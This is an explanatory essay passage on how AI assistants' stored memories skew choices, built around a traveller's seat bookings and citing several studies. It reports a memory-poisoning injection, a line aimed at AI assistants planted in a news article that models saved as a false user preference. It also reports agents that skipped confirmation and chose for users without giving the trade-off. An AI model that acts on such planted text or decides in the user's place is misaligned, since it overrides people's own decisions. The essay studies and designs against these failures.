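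A remembered preference can also lead an assistant to make a decision that the user should make. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 100 everyday questions and varied only the memory they had stored about the user. Twenty of the questions were choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. To plant a false preference, Cahyono added a line aimed at AI assistants to a news article and had the models summarise it. Two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, always saved the line as the user's wish for very short answers without warnings.

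| Share of answers that chose for the user without giving the trade-off | Neutral memory | User had asked for short, simple answers | Planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 38% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 33% | 95% |

Each figure covers 40 answers, and an answer counted only if two AI judges agreed. Of the other three models, one chose for the user in 38 per cent of answers after the planted line, and two never did. Some of the effect may come from shorter answers, since Gemini's median answer across all 100 questions shrank from 482 words to 4. But the saved preference concerned only the style of the answers, and the user never asked the assistant to choose.

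Neither study tests notes created by constrained choices. Jang and colleagues supplied preferences that they treated as true, and Cahyono's notes came from statements, remarks and planted text. The two studies and the agents' overbroad notes make the later steps of the aisle-seat loop plausible, but the first step remains untested.

Memory also appears to narrow what an assistant offers. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took preferences from 1,000 real conversations and asked open-ended questions on related topics, ten times each, where the preference didn't have to decide the answer. With a memory system, all ten answers were essentially the same for about 34 per cent of questions, compared with 9.5 per cent with the full conversation history and 6 per cent with neither. The full history may have had less effect because it mixed the preference in with dozens of unrelated conversations,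 whereas a memory system picks it out.

### What to record with a choice

A better record of the first booking would describe the situation as well as the seat.

| What to record | First booking | What the assistant can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | Aisle and middle seats | The traveller chose an aisle seat over a middle one |
| What was unavailable | All window seats | The booking doesn't compare aisle with window |
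| Order | By row number | The list didn't favour either kind of seat |
| Default | No seat preselected | The traveller made an active choice |
| Who was present | The traveller alone | No companion's needs affected the choice |
| Confidence | Aisle over middle 80%, aisle over window 50% | The second comparison is still open |

If the traveller had been with a small child, they might have wanted the aisle for that trip only. The assistant learned that the traveller probably prefers aisle seats to middle ones, and the record keeps that information.

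The order matters more for the next three bookings. Suppose that when aisle seats come first, people who prefer the aisle book an aisle seat 95 per cent of the time, and people who prefer the window do so 60 per cent of the time. Each aisle booking then multiplies the odds that the user prefers the aisle by 95/60, or about 1.6, instead of 4.

| Belief that the traveller prefers aisle to window | Every booking treated as a free choice | Using the better record |
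|---|---|---|
| After the first booking | 80% | 50% |
| After the second | 94% | 61% |
| After the third | 98% | 71% |
| After the fourth | 99.6% | 80% |
| After booking a window seat on a fifth flight, with aisle seats still first | 98% | 33% |

The three bookings from ordered lists provide about as much evidence as one free choice. The window booking is stronger evidence because the traveller went against the order, as an employee does when rejecting a default. The belief of the assistant with the poorer record barely changes after that booking. If the assistant had shown only aisle seats after the first flight, the belief should have stayed at 50 per cent however many the traveller booked. A booking site could estimate figures like the 95 and 60 per cent by showing some travellers seats in random order, as Expedia did with hotels.

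Current memory systems record less than this. *BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds its memory from the shopping logs of the Chinese site Taobao. Each entry records a product, its attributes, what the user did and when, but not what else was on the screen. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Each of its notes records a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it covers and whether it still holds, so a note about an order for oat milk can be limited to a single delivery.

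Lu and colleagues compared these notes with plain ones by training a second version without the extra fields. The fields raised two assistants' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points. They also raised the average score on delivery, shopping and travel tasks, but the assistants with plain notes more often succeeded in all four attempts at a task. No field is specifically for the options the user could have chosen, although these could be recorded in the evidence field.

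Careful wording may not be enough to stop an agent from applying a note too broadly. In the study of agents that skipped confirmation, notes that read as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest testing how agents act on their notes as well as reading the notes. They also suggest training models to treat remembered preferences as evidence when the stakes are high. By contrast, the agent instructions in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) call the current user's stored preferences "authoritative", which gives an agent that follows them little reason to question a note about aisle seats.

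### When the assistant does the buying

The record needs one more entry if the assistant picks the seat itself. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 language models choose between New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, each with the hotels in two orders. Five mostly small models picked the first hotel between 88 and 100 per cent of the time. The others responded to the hotels' features, but price influenced some much more than others. On identical tasks, these models' average booking ranged from $247 to $393 a night.

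In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) placed eight products at random in a two-row grid. All three models they studied in detail favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. Telling a model to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when the models received a plain list of data instead of a page. These models are now old, but in *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models and found that agents also favour certain websites. When an item from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site, the models still chose it about two thirds of the time.

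If an agent books the first seat on a list and saves it as the traveller's preference, the note reflects the order of the list and the model's behaviour rather than what the traveller prefers. The record should therefore show whether the agent or the traveller chose the seat. Even the traveller's approval of the agent's pick is weak evidence of a preference, because the traveller has only accepted a default.

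Unlike a person, an agent can face the same list several times in different orders without remembering its earlier answers. If its choice changes with the order, it can ask the traveller. If it always picks the same seat, the order isn't responsible, but the choice may still reflect a bias in the model rather than the traveller's preference. Shops can also influence agents by preselecting add-ons, which the agent can decline. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in simulated shops that do this and list the platform's preferred products first.

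### Asking, offering again and letting notes expire

Suppose the traveller would pay $20 to avoid the wrong seat and $1 to avoid answering a question. If the assistant is 80 per cent sure that the traveller prefers the aisle, the expected loss from booking without asking is 0.2 × $20 = $4, so it should ask. If the poorer record makes it 99.6 per cent sure, the expected loss is only 8 cents, so it won't ask the question that would correct the record.

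The assistant could instead offer the missing option again by showing window and aisle seats side by side on the next flight that has both. This doesn't interrupt the traveller, but a single free choice only moves the belief from 50 to 80 per cent. If the assistant listed window seats first, an aisle booking would be stronger evidence, raising the belief from 50 to 89 per cent if the order works the same way in reverse. But the same order would lead 60 per cent of travellers who prefer the aisle to book a window seat, which is a serious drawback.

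| | Interruptions | Privacy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | One question, or more if the assistant loses the answer | The traveller may reveal a reason, such as a medical condition | People sometimes misdescribe what they want |
| Offering the option again | None | The record gains another choice | Learning is slow, and the order can still sway the choice |
| Letting the note expire | None at first, but the assistant may have to ask again later | The assistant stores less | Correct notes disappear along with wrong ones |

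Assistants may also be bad at remembering when not to ask. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a case in which four memory systems had all stored a user's objection to being contacted, but only one showed the objection to the assistant when it was deciding whether to get in touch.

An expiry date won't break the loop if every aisle booking renews the note. Only a booking made after the traveller compared aisle and window seats should renew it. The system that Wang, Fang and colleagues built on Taobao's logs can make some notes dormant, hiding them until new evidence arrives, but it removes a note only when later behaviour directly contradicts it. For the traveller, that would be a window booking, which is less likely when the assistant lists aisle seats first.

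Users could correct some notes themselves if they could see them. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, calls for memory that users can control. The agents in the confirmation study used the memory tool that Anthropic offers developers. It keeps notes in files, so a developer could show them to the user. But a traveller who has booked four aisle seats might read the note "prefers aisle seats" and leave it alone, whereas the note "Window seats sold out on the first flight" would give them a reason to reconsider.

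A correction's effect also depends on whether it changes the memory, the conversation or both. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each 15-turn conversation and tested ways to undo it. Restoring the correct memory removed 70 per cent of the error's remaining effect, restoring the correct conversation removed 28 per cent, and doing both removed 98 per cent. A traveller who says "a window this time, please" may get one window seat while the stored note stays unchanged.

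### Overriding the user

An assistant that looks for constraints behind every choice could end up ignoring what its user does. A traveller who books an aisle seat ten times might have had a hidden reason each time, but an assistant that kept suggesting window seats on the assumption that the traveller prefers them would be worse than one that took the bookings at face value. That assumption would also be hard to disprove, because the assistant could explain away any further aisle bookings in the same way.

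The better record gives some protection against this. A choice loses weight only when the record shows a specific constraint, such as a sold-out row or a biased list, and free choices keep their full weight. Discounting the first booking also moved the belief in an aisle preference to 50 per cent, because a lack of evidence for that preference isn't evidence for a window preference. The assistant can therefore leave the matter open and ask.

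Asking doesn't fully answer the objection, because a question can influence the person who hears it. "Would you like a window seat for once?" invites a different answer from "Window or aisle?", and someone who has never thought about seats may form a preference on the spot. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. If they do, the assistant's wording and its account of the trade-off help shape the preference, and the user should be able to see both. In Cahyono's study, the models went wrong by hiding the trade-off. When they first listed what the user needed to know, without looking at the stored profile, they chose for the user much less often. DeepSeek's rate fell from 60 to 15 per cent in a test where the user had also asked for a simple answer.

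Repeated questions can also put pressure on the traveller. Once the traveller has answered "aisle", the assistant should save that as something the traveller said, and ask again only if the traveller's needs seem to have changed.
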